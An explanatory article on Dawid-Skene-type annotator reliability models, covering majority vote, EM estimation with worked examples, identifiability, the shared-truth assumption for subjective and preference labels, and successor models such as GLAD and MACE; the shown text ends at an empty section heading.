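# Annotator reliability models of the Dawid-Skene type and labels with no single correct answer

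## What problem do annotator reliability models solve, and what can a label be right about?

Annotator reliability models are statistical methods that use the labels several people have given to the same data to estimate how often each annotator errs and which label each item should have. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to measure errors in patients' records. Machine learning researchers now use it and its descendants to choose labels for training and testing AI systems. Most of these models make the shared-truth assumption that every item has one true label, the same for all annotators, and that each annotator is trying to report it. This is easy to accept for a chest X-ray, but harder when annotators are judging how sad a headline is or which of two chatbot answers is better.

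Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had independently examined each man's X-ray and noted whether the pleura, the lining of the lungs, had thickened. They agreed about 1,547 of the men and disagreed about the other 145. In twelve cases, readers 1 and 2 saw thickening and reader 3 did not. The problem is deciding what to record for these men.

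### Majority vote and the circle behind it

The usual way to combine annotators' labels is majority vote, which records the label that most annotators gave. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) attributes its dominance in machine learning to convenience, since annotation platforms allowed for a single label per item and most projects adopted the practice.

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, but the X-ray readers were not equally accurate. Walter and Irwig estimated that reader 2 reported thickening in 3.5% of the men who had none, against about 1% for each of the other readers, and also missed more of the real cases. From these estimates, Bayes' rule gives a film that only reader 2 marked positive roughly a 6% chance of showing real thickening. The chance is about 27% if the only positive came from reader 1 or reader 3. Majority vote labels all of these men "no thickening"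 and discards this difference in probability, which would matter a good deal to a doctor deciding whom to call back.

The label that most annotators choose can be the less likely one. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through an invented case with two categories, where category 1 covers only a fifth of all items. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two overuse category 1, giving that answer to 40% and 30% of the items that belong in category 2. The third recognises 90% of true category 1 items, so a "2" from that person is strong evidence for category 2. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00975 for a category 1 item that receives these three answers and 0.0768 for a category 2 item that does. The chance that the majority is right is therefore 0.11.

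All of this assumes that the error rates are known, and in practice they aren't. An analyst who knew which men really had thickened pleura could easily count each reader's mistakes, and one who knew how often each reader was wrong could use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each man was to have the condition. But an analyst who has only the readers' answers knows neither, and working out either one seems to require knowing the other.

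One way to estimate annotators' reliability is to test them on items with known answers. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, scored online workers on items that experts had already labelled, then used those scores to weight the workers' votes on new items. This raised accuracy over majority voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points for judging which of two events came first. But the method needs items with trustworthy answers, which aren't always available. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined standard to compare against, and they warn against the shortcut of assuming that the senior clinician is always right.

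Dawid and Skene's alternative needs no answer key. The analyst starts with a provisional guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, estimates each annotator's error rates against it, and uses those rates to improve the guess. These steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. On the X-rays, reader 1 missed 14.5% of real cases when measured against the majority vote, but 23.5% according to the final estimate. The majority vote had made the readers look too accurate, partly because each reader's own vote counted toward the standard. The correction is uncertain, though, with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

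### From anaesthetists to crowds

The data in the 1979 paper came from five anaesthetists, who read standard forms describing 45 patients and graded each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist graded all the patients three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, use the same data to demonstrate modern software for the model. They say the model aims to recover the true category of each item, to the extent that such a category is "meaningful and well-defined".

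For some years the method was used mainly in medical statistics. In the 1990s Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues applied it to planetary science in *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*. The Magellan spacecraft had sent back more than 30,000 radar images of Venus, showing perhaps a million small volcanoes, and the team wanted to automate the search for them. The program needed labelled examples, but the geologists who supplied them disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their own labels when they saw the same image again.

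Crowdsourcing then made this problem common. Snow and colleagues bought 21,690 labels for less than 26 dollars on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers were anonymous and their skill varied widely, which is the situation the model was built for. Passonneau and Carpenter later had 228 such workers choose the dictionary sense of a word in context. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence and combined them with the Dawid-Skene model. Each finished label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for one from a trained student.

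Researchers still use the method. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well AI models recognise what they see and hear in videos, uses it to merge annotators' votes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it with two language models as annotators and 400 human labels as an anchor. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares against established methods, including majority vote, Dawid-Skene and two of Dawid-Skene's successors, from 2009 and 2013.

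### What a label can be right about

These projects all refer to "true" labels, but the labels are true in different senses. Whether there is a volcano at a given spot on Venus doesn't depend on what four geologists see in a grainy radar image, and a label is wrong if it doesn't match what is there. All four geologists can make the same error, and a better image could reveal it. Their agreement is only evidence about what is on the ground.

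A word-sense label is right or wrong relative to a convention. Snow and colleagues asked workers to sort uses of the word "president" into three senses: the head of a firm or university, the head of a country other than the United States, and the US president. Lexicographers and task designers chose these divisions, but an answer can still be clearly wrong under them. The experts' answer key had put a sentence about the Egyptian president under company heads; the workers voted nine to one against it, and the researchers agreed that the key was mistaken. One can find such an error by consulting the convention or the people who maintain it. The convention can also change. Passonneau and Carpenter found that trained annotators and online workers disagreed about two neighbouring senses of the verb "meet", and the next version of the dictionary dropped the sense that the workers had favoured.

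An annotator in the source data for Snow and colleagues' emotion task scored the headline "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'" 30 out of 100 for anger, 40 for surprise and 0 for joy. If the scores are meant to record each annotator's own response, a second reader who scores anger at 80 doesn't contradict the first. That reader could still have made an error by misreading the headline, typing 3 instead of 30, reversing the scale, or reporting a feeling they didn't have. But evidence of such an error has to come from that reader, for instance from asking them again, because nine other people's scores record only those people's own responses.

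*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) contrasts two kinds of model. The usual kind gives item *j* a single truth, μ<sub>j</sub>. The alternative gives each annotator *i* their own truth for that item, μ<sub>ij</sub>, which is the answer they would intend to give. It also has a separate term for passing lapses that make the recorded answer differ from the intended one, so annotators can still be wrong even when each has their own truth.

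The wording of a task often determines what makes a label correct. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators themselves believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. For example, "Do you find this comment hateful?" is a descriptive question, while "Does this comment meet the definition below?" is prescriptive. An annotator who lets personal feeling override the definition in the second case has made a mistake. Many tasks don't make clear which kind of annotation is intended, so two conscientious annotators can answer different questions without knowing it.

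### Where disagreement comes from

Researchers have classified the causes of annotator disagreement in many ways. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), for example, sorts them by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator. Sorting by what the annotator did is more useful for judging reliability models, and four cases account for most disagreement.

Slips and spam are the least controversial kinds of labelling error. People tire and click the wrong box; Smyth and colleagues noticed that a few hours of looking at images severely taxed their labellers' concentration. Spam is worse, because the worker ignores the item and answers at random or always gives the same answer, usually to collect the fee faster. Xu and Jurgens report one study, across four language tasks, in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time. That figure is not a rate of carelessness,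 since people also change their minds.

An annotator can also work carefully on the wrong task. Someone who should report the emotion a writer expresses, but instead reports the emotion the text arouses, will seem consistent and thoughtful even though their labels are useless for the purpose. The remedy is better instructions, because more attention from the annotator would not help.

Some items are ambiguous only because the evidence is limited. After long discussion, the Venus geologists put the chance of a volcano at 0.50 where a summit pit was the only visible sign, although a volcano either was or was not there. A sentence with two natural readings is more deeply ambiguous, because more information about the sentence may not favour either reading.

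The remaining disagreements come from different standards or feelings among people who paid attention and understood the question. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites the finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically label hate speech differently from online crowd workers. Professional training does not remove such differences. *Inter-rater variability for the American Society of Anesthesiologists classification* reports a survey in which 1,283 anaesthetists and surgeons graded eight described patients on a standard scale of fitness for surgery, a task close to the one in the 1979 data. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More than 80% said they would take the underlying disease, such as a cancer, into account, so the rest were presumably grading the same patients by a different rule.

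Annotators genuinely disagree when they give different answers although each has attended to the item, understood the task and would stand by their answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that such disagreement can occur in the same dataset as error, and even on the same item. Someone looking only at the labels may be unable to tell the two apart. In Walter and Irwig's results, reader 2 might have been less accurate than the other two readers, or might have been using different diagnostic criteria despite efforts to standardise the readers' definitions. The model outputs an error rate in either case.

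### Affective ratings and preference labels

The question is pressing for two kinds of label. One is the affective rating, a label or score for an emotion, mood or feeling. It may name an emotion, like the anger and joy scores for the headline, or use a general dimension such as valence (how pleasant) or arousal (how activated). Experts disagree on these ratings. In the headline data, one expert's scores correlated with the mean of the other experts' scores at an average of 0.76 for valence and only 0.46 for surprise. When Snow and colleagues corrected each worker's numeric scores for personal bias, the correlation with the experts improved by just 0.6%. The gains of 4.0 and 3.4 points on the other tasks came from a different method and measure, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that individual bias was not the main reason workers' scores differed from experts'.

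Affective ratings can also concern any of the three kinds of truth. *DAiSEE* (2016) presents 9,068 short videos of people and uses Dawid-Skene to give each clip one "correct" level of boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. The label could be about what the filmed person felt, which is a fact the annotators can't observe directly. It could also be about what such a face conventionally conveys, or about how the clip strikes the viewer. Each annotator is the final authority only on the last reading.

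A preference label records which of two outputs an annotator thought was better. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) gives the example of selecting the better of several AI responses to a prompt. Developers commonly use these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on that prediction. A single choice can depend on fact, convention and personal taste at once. One answer may contain a false date, and the guidelines may tell annotators to favour caution. If two answers are both accurate and follow the guidelines, one annotator may prefer the blunter and another the warmer without either being mistaken. The data show only which answer the annotator chose, not which of these reasons led to the choice.

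## How does Dawid-Skene estimate error rates without knowing the right answers?

Annotators' error rates affect how often they agree with one another. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal label the same video clips "amused" or "not amused", and assume for now that every clip has a right answer. Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Ann and Ben then agree on 58% of the clips, because they are both right on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. Ann and Cal also agree on 58%, and Ben and Cal agree on 52%.

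An analyst who has only the annotators' labels, and doesn't know the right label for any clip, can observe these three agreement rates and use them to calculate Ann's accuracy. The analyst gives each person a score equal to twice their accuracy minus 1, so that someone flipping a coin scores 0 and a perfect annotator scores 1. Doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their two scores, which is 0.16 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Cal, and 0.04 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ann's score, 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. Her score is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%.

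Dawid and Skene's model uses the same kind of inference for any number of labels and annotators. It also allows for an annotator who recognises one label well and another badly.

### The model

The model is a simplified two-stage account of how a set of labels comes about. First, each item receives a latent label, which is unobserved and assumed to be its true label. An item's latent label is *k* with probability π<sub>k</sub>, called the prevalence of label *k*. The prevalences add up to 1.

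Next, each annotator answers, with probabilities that depend on the latent label. We write θ<sub>j</sub>(*l* | *k*) for the probability that annotator *j* answers *l* when the latent label is *k*. These probabilities form the annotator's confusion matrix, which has one row for each latent label and one column for each answer. If Ben's row for "amused" is 0.7 and 0.3, he recognises 70% of amused clips and calls the other 30% "not amused". Every row adds up to 1, and a perfect annotator has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

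These two sets of numbers give the probability of any combination of answers. Let *y*<sub>ij</sub> be the label that annotator *j* gave to item *i*. If the latent label were *k*, the probability of that label arising and of everyone answering as they did would be π<sub>k</sub> multiplied by one θ for each answer. Since nobody knows the latent label, the model adds up this quantity over all the labels it could be:

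P(answers on item *i*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>j</sub>(*y*<sub>ij</sub> | *k*)

Here Σ<sub>k</sub> means "add up over the possible latent labels" and ∏<sub>j</sub> means "multiply over the annotators who labelled this item". An annotator contributes one factor for each time they labelled the item, and none if they skipped it. Multiplying is valid only if the answers are conditionally independent, which means that once the latent label is fixed, one annotator's answer gives no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption.

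The product of the probabilities for all the items is the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset under a given set of prevalences and confusion matrices. Dawid and Skene's estimates are the prevalences and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

Dawid-Skene can require estimating many values. With *K* labels, each annotator has *K* rows of *K* − 1 free numbers, and the prevalences add another *K* − 1. This gives seven unknowns for the two-label problem with Ann, Ben and Cal, and 63 for the 1979 data, which have five anaesthetists and four grades. Because the number grows with the square of the number of labels, a long list of emotions needs far more annotations than a yes-or-no question.

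### Expectation-maximization

An analyst who knew the latent labels could count each annotator's mistakes. Expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for problems with missing data, replaces the missing labels with probabilities so that the analyst can estimate those counts.

The usual starting point is each item's vote shares. A clip with two votes for "amused" and one against starts with probability 2/3 of being amused. Two steps then alternate. The M-step, for "maximization", treats the current probabilities as fractional counts. Writing *q*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) for the probability that item *i* has latent label *k*, it sets

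π<sub>k</sub> = average of *q*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) over all items

θ<sub>j</sub>(*l* | *k*) = (sum of *q*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) over items that *j* labelled *l*) / (sum of *q*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) over all items that *j* labelled)

The E-step, for "expectation", then uses these estimates to recalculate each item's probabilities by Bayes' rule:

*q*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) = π<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>j</sub>(*y*<sub>ij</sub> | *k*), divided by the same expression added up over all labels

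The result is the item's posterior, the probability of each latent label given the answers.

As an example of an E-step, suppose Ann labels a clip "amused" and Ben and Cal label it "not amused". The current estimates are that the two labels are equally common, and that Ann is 90% accurate on both labels and Ben and Cal are each 60% accurate on both. If the clip is amused, Ann is right and the others are wrong, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. If it isn't, Ann is wrong and the others are right, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The first number is four times the second, so "amused" gets a probability of 0.8 although the majority voted against it.

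The same result is easier to follow as odds. Ann's answer multiplies the odds of "amused" by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Ben's and Cal's answers each multiply them by 0.4/0.6, so the final odds are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so the E-step resembles a weighted vote, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out. At these accuracies, six people like Ben would all have to vote against Ann to outweigh her. The resemblance is only partial when a person's confusion matrix has different error rates for different labels, because the weight of their vote then depends on which label they chose.

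The M-step needs more than one clip. Here are five, with the posteriors that the same E-step gives them:

| Clip | Ann | Ben | Cal | P(amused) | P(not amused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amused | not | not | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | amused | amused | amused | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | not | not | not | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | not | not | amused | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | not | amused | not | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The "amused" column adds up to 2.00, so the five clips count as two amused clips and three others, and the estimated prevalence of "amused" falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Ann said "amused" on clips 1 and 2, which account for 1.75 of the 2.00 amused clips, so her new rate of recognising amusement is 0.88. She said "not amused" on the other three, which account for 2.75 of the 3.00 remaining clips, a rate of 0.92. Ben and Cal each began with a single accuracy of 60%. Ben said "amused" on clips 2 and 5, so his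 rate falls to 0.53 for amused clips and rises to 0.68 for the others. Cal's new rates are the same. After one M-step, both men's estimated rates are therefore higher for recognising the absence of amusement than its presence.

Another E-step with these values lowers the probability that clip 1 is amused from 0.80 to about 0.77, and another M-step follows. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, so an implementation can stop once the changes become negligible. Toloka's implementation, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*, stops by default when a round improves the fit by less than 0.00001, or after 100 rounds. The abstract of the 1979 paper describes EM as a "slow but sure" way to get the estimates, but it is no longer slow. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which EM took 3.2 seconds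 to process the labels that 762 annotators had given to 19,033 items.

EM can end at a local optimum, a solution better than those near it but not the best overall. Where it ends depends on where it starts. One natural starting point, giving every label the same probability on every item, fails. No item then counts more toward one latent label than toward another, so the M-step makes all the rows of each annotator's confusion matrix identical. The annotators' answers therefore can't help distinguish the latent labels, and the next E-step returns the same equal probabilities. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, identify this starting point as a saddle point, where the algorithm stays put although better solutions exist.

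Starting EM from vote shares avoids this problem, and it worked well in tests reported by Ibrahim and colleagues. On three sets of Mechanical Turk labels for items with known answers, majority vote was wrong on 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% of items. EM reduced these error rates to 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3%. Starting EM from the output of a more elaborate algorithm instead lowered the first rate to 29.6%, left the second unchanged and corrected about one more item out of 800 in the third set. A poor starting point could do more harm when the labels are noisier or there are fewer annotators.

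### The anaesthetists' grades

In Dawid and Skene's own example, each of the 45 patients had seven grades from 1 to 4, because anaesthetist 1 graded everyone three times. All seven grades agreed for only 16 patients. The method's final estimates made grade 1 the most likely for 18 patients, grade 2 for 19, grade 3 for five and grade 4 for three.

For most patients, a simple vote would give the same grade. The model broke one tie, for patient 12, and twice assigned a grade other than the most common one. It assigned grade 4 to patient 36, who had received grade 3 four times and grade 4 three times, and to patient 2, who had received grade 3 five times and grade 4 twice.

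The model gave some of these grades a probability of 100%, including grade 4 for patient 36 and grade 2 for patient 3, who had received four 2s and three 1s. Zhao and colleagues find such certainty very unlikely given how much the anaesthetists disagreed. They also point out that patient 11 was the only one whom all the anaesthetists placed in grade 4, so the data contained hardly any evidence about how well anyone recognised that grade.

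The certainty comes from zeros in the confusion matrices. Anaesthetist 2 gave grade 4 only to patients 2, 11 and 36, and the model's final estimates put only those three in grade 4. The estimated chance that anaesthetist 2 would give a 4 to a grade 3 patient is therefore zero. In the E-step, that zero makes the whole product for grade 3 zero, so no evidence from the other anaesthetists could move patient 2 or patient 36 into that grade. The M-step then counts both patients as grade 4 again, so the zero remains. Similarly, anaesthetist 5 gave patient 3 a 2 but never gave a 2 to anyone the model placed in grade 1, so the model rules out grade 1 for patient 3.

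Zhao and colleagues blame redundant parameters, arguing that the prevalences don't belong in the model because they can be calculated from the patients' posteriors. This is doubtful, because the confusion matrices can be calculated from the posteriors too, and with enough overlapping labels the data determine the prevalences. Their alternative method gives patient 36 a 73% chance of being grade 3 and splits patient 3 evenly between grades 1 and 2. These answers look more sensible, but the method reaches them partly by averaging the evidence across annotators, whereas Bayes' rule requires multiplying it if the annotators' errors are independent.

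A simpler remedy is to start with a weak expectation about each annotator, known as a prior. Pullin and colleagues used a prior roughly equivalent to adding eight imaginary answers to each row of a confusion matrix, 60% of them correct. With four grades, this gives each kind of error about one imaginary instance. Anaesthetist 2's rate of grading a 3 as a 4, estimated from five real patients, would then be about 8% instead of zero, and the other anaesthetists' grades would count again. Passonneau and Carpenter used a weaker prior that added only a fraction of a count.

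Dawid and Skene were aware that they had little data for the number of estimates they were making. Their example estimates 63 unknowns from 315 grades, and only three patients inform the estimates for grade 4. Citing the 1979 paper, Zhao and colleagues warn that with so many parameters it would be "naive to expect" the usual large-sample guarantees of maximum likelihood. The original analysis also assumed that anaesthetist 1's three rounds of grading were independent.

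### What makes the error rates recoverable

Finding the best-fitting values is of little use if very different values fit equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable when unlimited data would be consistent with only one set of values. Dawid and Skene did not prove that their model was identifiable. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that when they published, nobody understood whether it was or how their algorithm would converge. Later work on tensors, which are tables with three or more dimensions, established conditions under which the model is identifiable.

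The first condition is that there are at least three annotators. Two people answering a yes-or-no question can produce four combinations of answers, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence and each person's two error rates), so many different sets of values will reproduce the data exactly. With a third annotator, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that three annotators are sufficient for any number of labels if they label enough of the same items and each one's answers distinguish between all the labels.

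With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, however, there are only seven numbers from which to estimate seven unknowns. The model can therefore reproduce almost any set of answers, including answers from annotators whose errors are not independent, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its assumptions hold. A fourth annotator gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the six extra numbers can reveal a poor fit.

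Overlap between annotators matters as much as the amount of data. The calculation for Ann used the rate at which Ben and Cal agreed, which would be impossible to measure if they had never labelled the same clip. If one team labelled the first half of a dataset and another team the second half, only the assumption that both halves have the same prevalences would connect the two sets of estimates. Crowdsourced data are often sparse in this way because most workers label only a few items. One older method in the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues was designed for data in which every annotator labels every item. On the sparse labels for 800 pairs of sentences, it was wrong 49% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be.

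Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that need less overlap, with only pairs of annotators sharing items, provided that every label has an expert who almost always recognises it and almost never applies it to anything else. Such an expert may well exist for a species of bird, but is harder to identify for a label like "wistful".

The annotators' answers must also carry information. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of someone who chooses category 1 for 90% of items, whatever the item is. That person's answer multiplies the probability of both categories by the same number, which cancels out, so this kind of spam doesn't affect the posteriors. But such an annotator can't help to estimate anyone else's error rates either. If Cal guessed at random, his score would be 0, and the formula for Ann's accuracy would divide zero by zero.

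Someone who is always wrong, by contrast, is very informative, since on a yes-or-no question the analyst can simply reverse their answers. But the analyst has to know whose answers to reverse. The calculation for Ann gave the square of her score, 0.64, so her score could be 0.8 or −0.8. A score of −0.8 would make her right on 10% of clips and Ben and Cal right on 40% each, and would produce the same agreement rates as a score of 0.8.

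The full model has the same ambiguity. If you swap the prevalences of "amused" and "not amused" and swap the two rows in every annotator's confusion matrix, the sum in the likelihood contains the same terms in a different order. The model divides the clips into two groups, but the likelihood doesn't determine which group is the amused one. With four labels, there are 24 ways to assign the names to the groups, all with the same likelihood.

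Researchers resolve this by assuming that annotators are mostly right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the requirement that the largest entries in every confusion matrix lie on its diagonal, while *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites several papers that require only that the annotators' average accuracy be clearly above one half. Pullin and colleagues use a prior that also favours accurate annotators. Starting EM from vote shares has a similar effect in practice, because the first M-step treats the majority's answers as correct. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many annotators give reversed answers, but they had seen no sign of such labelling in any data they collected.

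Ibrahim and colleagues cite a result that, when the error rates are known, the chance of choosing the wrong latent label shrinks exponentially as annotators are added. This holds only if each added annotator provides new evidence about the same latent label.

### The assumptions

The method's results depend on six assumptions:

1. Shared truth. Each item has one latent label, the same for all annotators, and every answer is a report of it. The symbol *z* or *k* in the likelihood belongs to the item and never to the person, so the model has no way of recording that a clip is amusing to Ann and not to Ben.

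2. Exclusive categories. An item has exactly one latent label from a fixed list. The posteriors add up to 1, so evidence that a clip shows amusement is automatically evidence against every other label. A posterior of 0.5 for amusement and 0.5 for embarrassment means that the clip shows one or the other, with even odds, and not that it shows a mixture of both.

3. Conditional independence. Once the latent label is fixed, one answer says nothing about another. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which violates this. So, apparently, do the 1979 data. Among the eight patients whom the model placed in grades 3 and 4, anaesthetist 1 gave six the same grade all three times. Independent grading at the estimated error rates would have produced two or three such patients.

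4. Error rates that depend only on the latent label. An annotator is as likely to miss a faint smile as a loud laugh if both clips are "amused". Later versions of the model relax this by adding a measure of each item's difficulty.

5. Stable annotators. A person has one confusion matrix from the first item to the last, with no learning, tiredness or change of standard. Anaesthetist 1 changed at least one grade for 13 of the 45 patients over the three rounds, and the model treats all such changes as random error.

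6. Mostly better-than-chance answers. Enough annotators must be right often enough to attach the correct names to the groups of items that the model finds. If most of them misunderstand the task in the same way, the model will take their reading as the truth and count the people who understood it as unreliable.

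## What did later versions add, and what did they keep?

The main successors to Dawid-Skene changed its model of annotator errors to account for hard items, spammers, ordered scales and annotators with very little data, but they kept the shared-truth assumption. To see what each change does, suppose a man in a clip laughs after dropping a tray of glasses. Ann labels the clip "amused", and Ben and Cal label it "not amused". With their accuracies still at 90%, 60% and 60%, Dawid-Skene again gives "amused" a probability of 0.80. The model treats the split as a result of low skill, with Ben and Cal probably both mistaken.

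### Hard items

GLAD, a 2009 model from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, drops the assumption that an annotator is as accurate on a faint smile as on a loud laugh. For yes-or-no labels, the chance that annotator *j* labels item *i* correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α<sub>j</sub>β<sub>i</sub>))

Here α<sub>j</sub> is the annotator's ability and 1/β<sub>i</sub> is the item's difficulty. An annotator with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability reliably gives the wrong answer. As an item gets harder, every annotator's chance of being right moves toward 50%.

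Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images and bad labellers on 54%, while both were always right on the easy images. Majority vote got 11.2% of the labels wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but this is presumably reversed, because majority vote would make almost no errors with so many good labellers.) Dawid-Skene did worse than GLAD because it gives each bad labeller a single accuracy of about 77%, which is far too high for the hard images.

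GLAD was also tested on 160 photographs of smiles. Online workers judged whether each was a Duchenne smile, which involves a muscle around the eyes and is associated with enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 images, and majority vote matched on 115. Answering "no" every time would have matched on 102.

In GLAD, difficulty can account for the annotators' split over the man with the tray. If the three annotators' abilities give them their usual accuracies at β = 1, the odds of "amused" are 4<sup>β</sup> to 1. The probability of "amused" is then 0.80 at β = 1, as before, and 0.67 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 as β approaches 0.

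Even at 0.5, the clip has one true label, but the votes give no information about which label that is. If a thousand people who do well on other clips split evenly over this one, GLAD's best fit treats all of them as guessing, even if each person would repeat their own answer the next day.

GLAD gives each annotator a single ability instead of a confusion matrix, so it can't represent someone who recognises amusement well but applies that label too often. It also assumes that an item is equally difficult for everyone, so it can't represent a joke that is easy for people who know the language and hard for people who don't.

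### Spam

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, wanted to find workers who click quickly without regard to the question. In their model, each annotator has a trustworthiness τ<sub>j</sub>. With that probability, the annotator reports the true label exactly. Otherwise the annotator is spamming and draws an answer from a personal distribution ξ<sub>j</sub> that ignores the item. The resulting confusion matrix is

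θ<sub>j</sub>(*l* | *k*) = τ<sub>j</sub> · [*l* = *k*] + (1 − τ<sub>j</sub>) · ξ<sub>j</sub>(*l*)

where the bracket is 1 if the answer matches the latent label and 0 if it doesn't. This needs far fewer numbers than Dawid-Skene. With 20 emotion labels, MACE estimates 20 values per annotator and Dawid-Skene estimates 380.

MACE has fewer parameters because it assumes that annotators who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of real workers, but say it helps the model focus on detecting answers unrelated to the correct label. If a conscientious annotator often mistakes embarrassment for amusement but makes no other mistakes, MACE can only treat those answers as spam from someone who favours the label "amused".

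MACE can give the clip the same 0.80 probability of "amused" as Dawid-Skene, but with a different explanation of the votes. If Ann's trustworthiness is 0.8, Ben's and Cal's are 0.2, and all three are equally likely to choose either label when spamming, their accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, as before. If the man is amused, Ben and Cal must both have been spamming, because in MACE annotators give wrong answers only when they spam. Allowing for the chance that he isn't amused, the probability that Ben was spamming on this clip is 93%. If Ben and Cal always choose "not amused" when they spam, their votes carry less weight and the probability of "amused" rises to 0.85.

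On three of the Mechanical Turk tasks from Snow and colleagues, the trustworthiness estimates correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with how often workers matched the experts. These estimates used a prior that favoured extremes, so that workers either tried or didn't care. The labels improved less, with 93% accuracy on sentence pairs against 90% for majority vote. Dropping the quarter of items the model was least certain about raised accuracy to 98%, but people may have had reason to disagree on those items.

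*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) distinguishes spam from low accuracy. It scores annotators by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², where sensitivity is the share of positive items an annotator labels positive and specificity is the share of negative items they label negative. Someone whose answers don't depend on the true label scores 0, while a perfect annotator and one who is always wrong both score 1. Ann scores 0.64 and Ben 0.04, so Ben counts as nearly a spammer even if he watched the clip carefully.

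### Learning from the item as well as the votes

The models so far never look at the clip itself. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, combine the votes with a classifier that predicts the label from measured features of the item. They replace the prevalence, which is the same for every item, with a separate probability for each one:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · *x*<sub>i</sub>))

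Here *x*<sub>i</sub> lists the features of item *i* and *w* gives their weights. The E-step combines *p*<sub>i</sub> with each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. The M-step re-estimates those rates and retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities, so the classifier learns from the votes and also affects the label estimates.

The classifier acts like an extra voter. If the man's face resembles faces in clips that annotators usually called "not amused", it might give him only a 10% chance of being amused. The odds then fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9, and the probability of "amused" drops to 0.31. Ann's label now looks mistaken because of how annotators labelled other clips.

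In a test on 75 breast lesions, four radiologists served as annotators and biopsies provided the answer key. The classifier trained with the joint method had an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.828 for training on majority votes and 0.909 for training on the biopsy results. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The joint method's gain over majority votes was therefore more than half the gain from using biopsy results, though the dataset was small.

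Raykar and colleagues admit in footnotes that two of their assumptions are not strictly true. Each radiologist's error rates are not constant, because some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. Their answers are also not independent once the true label is fixed, because almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer.

### Annotators with few labels

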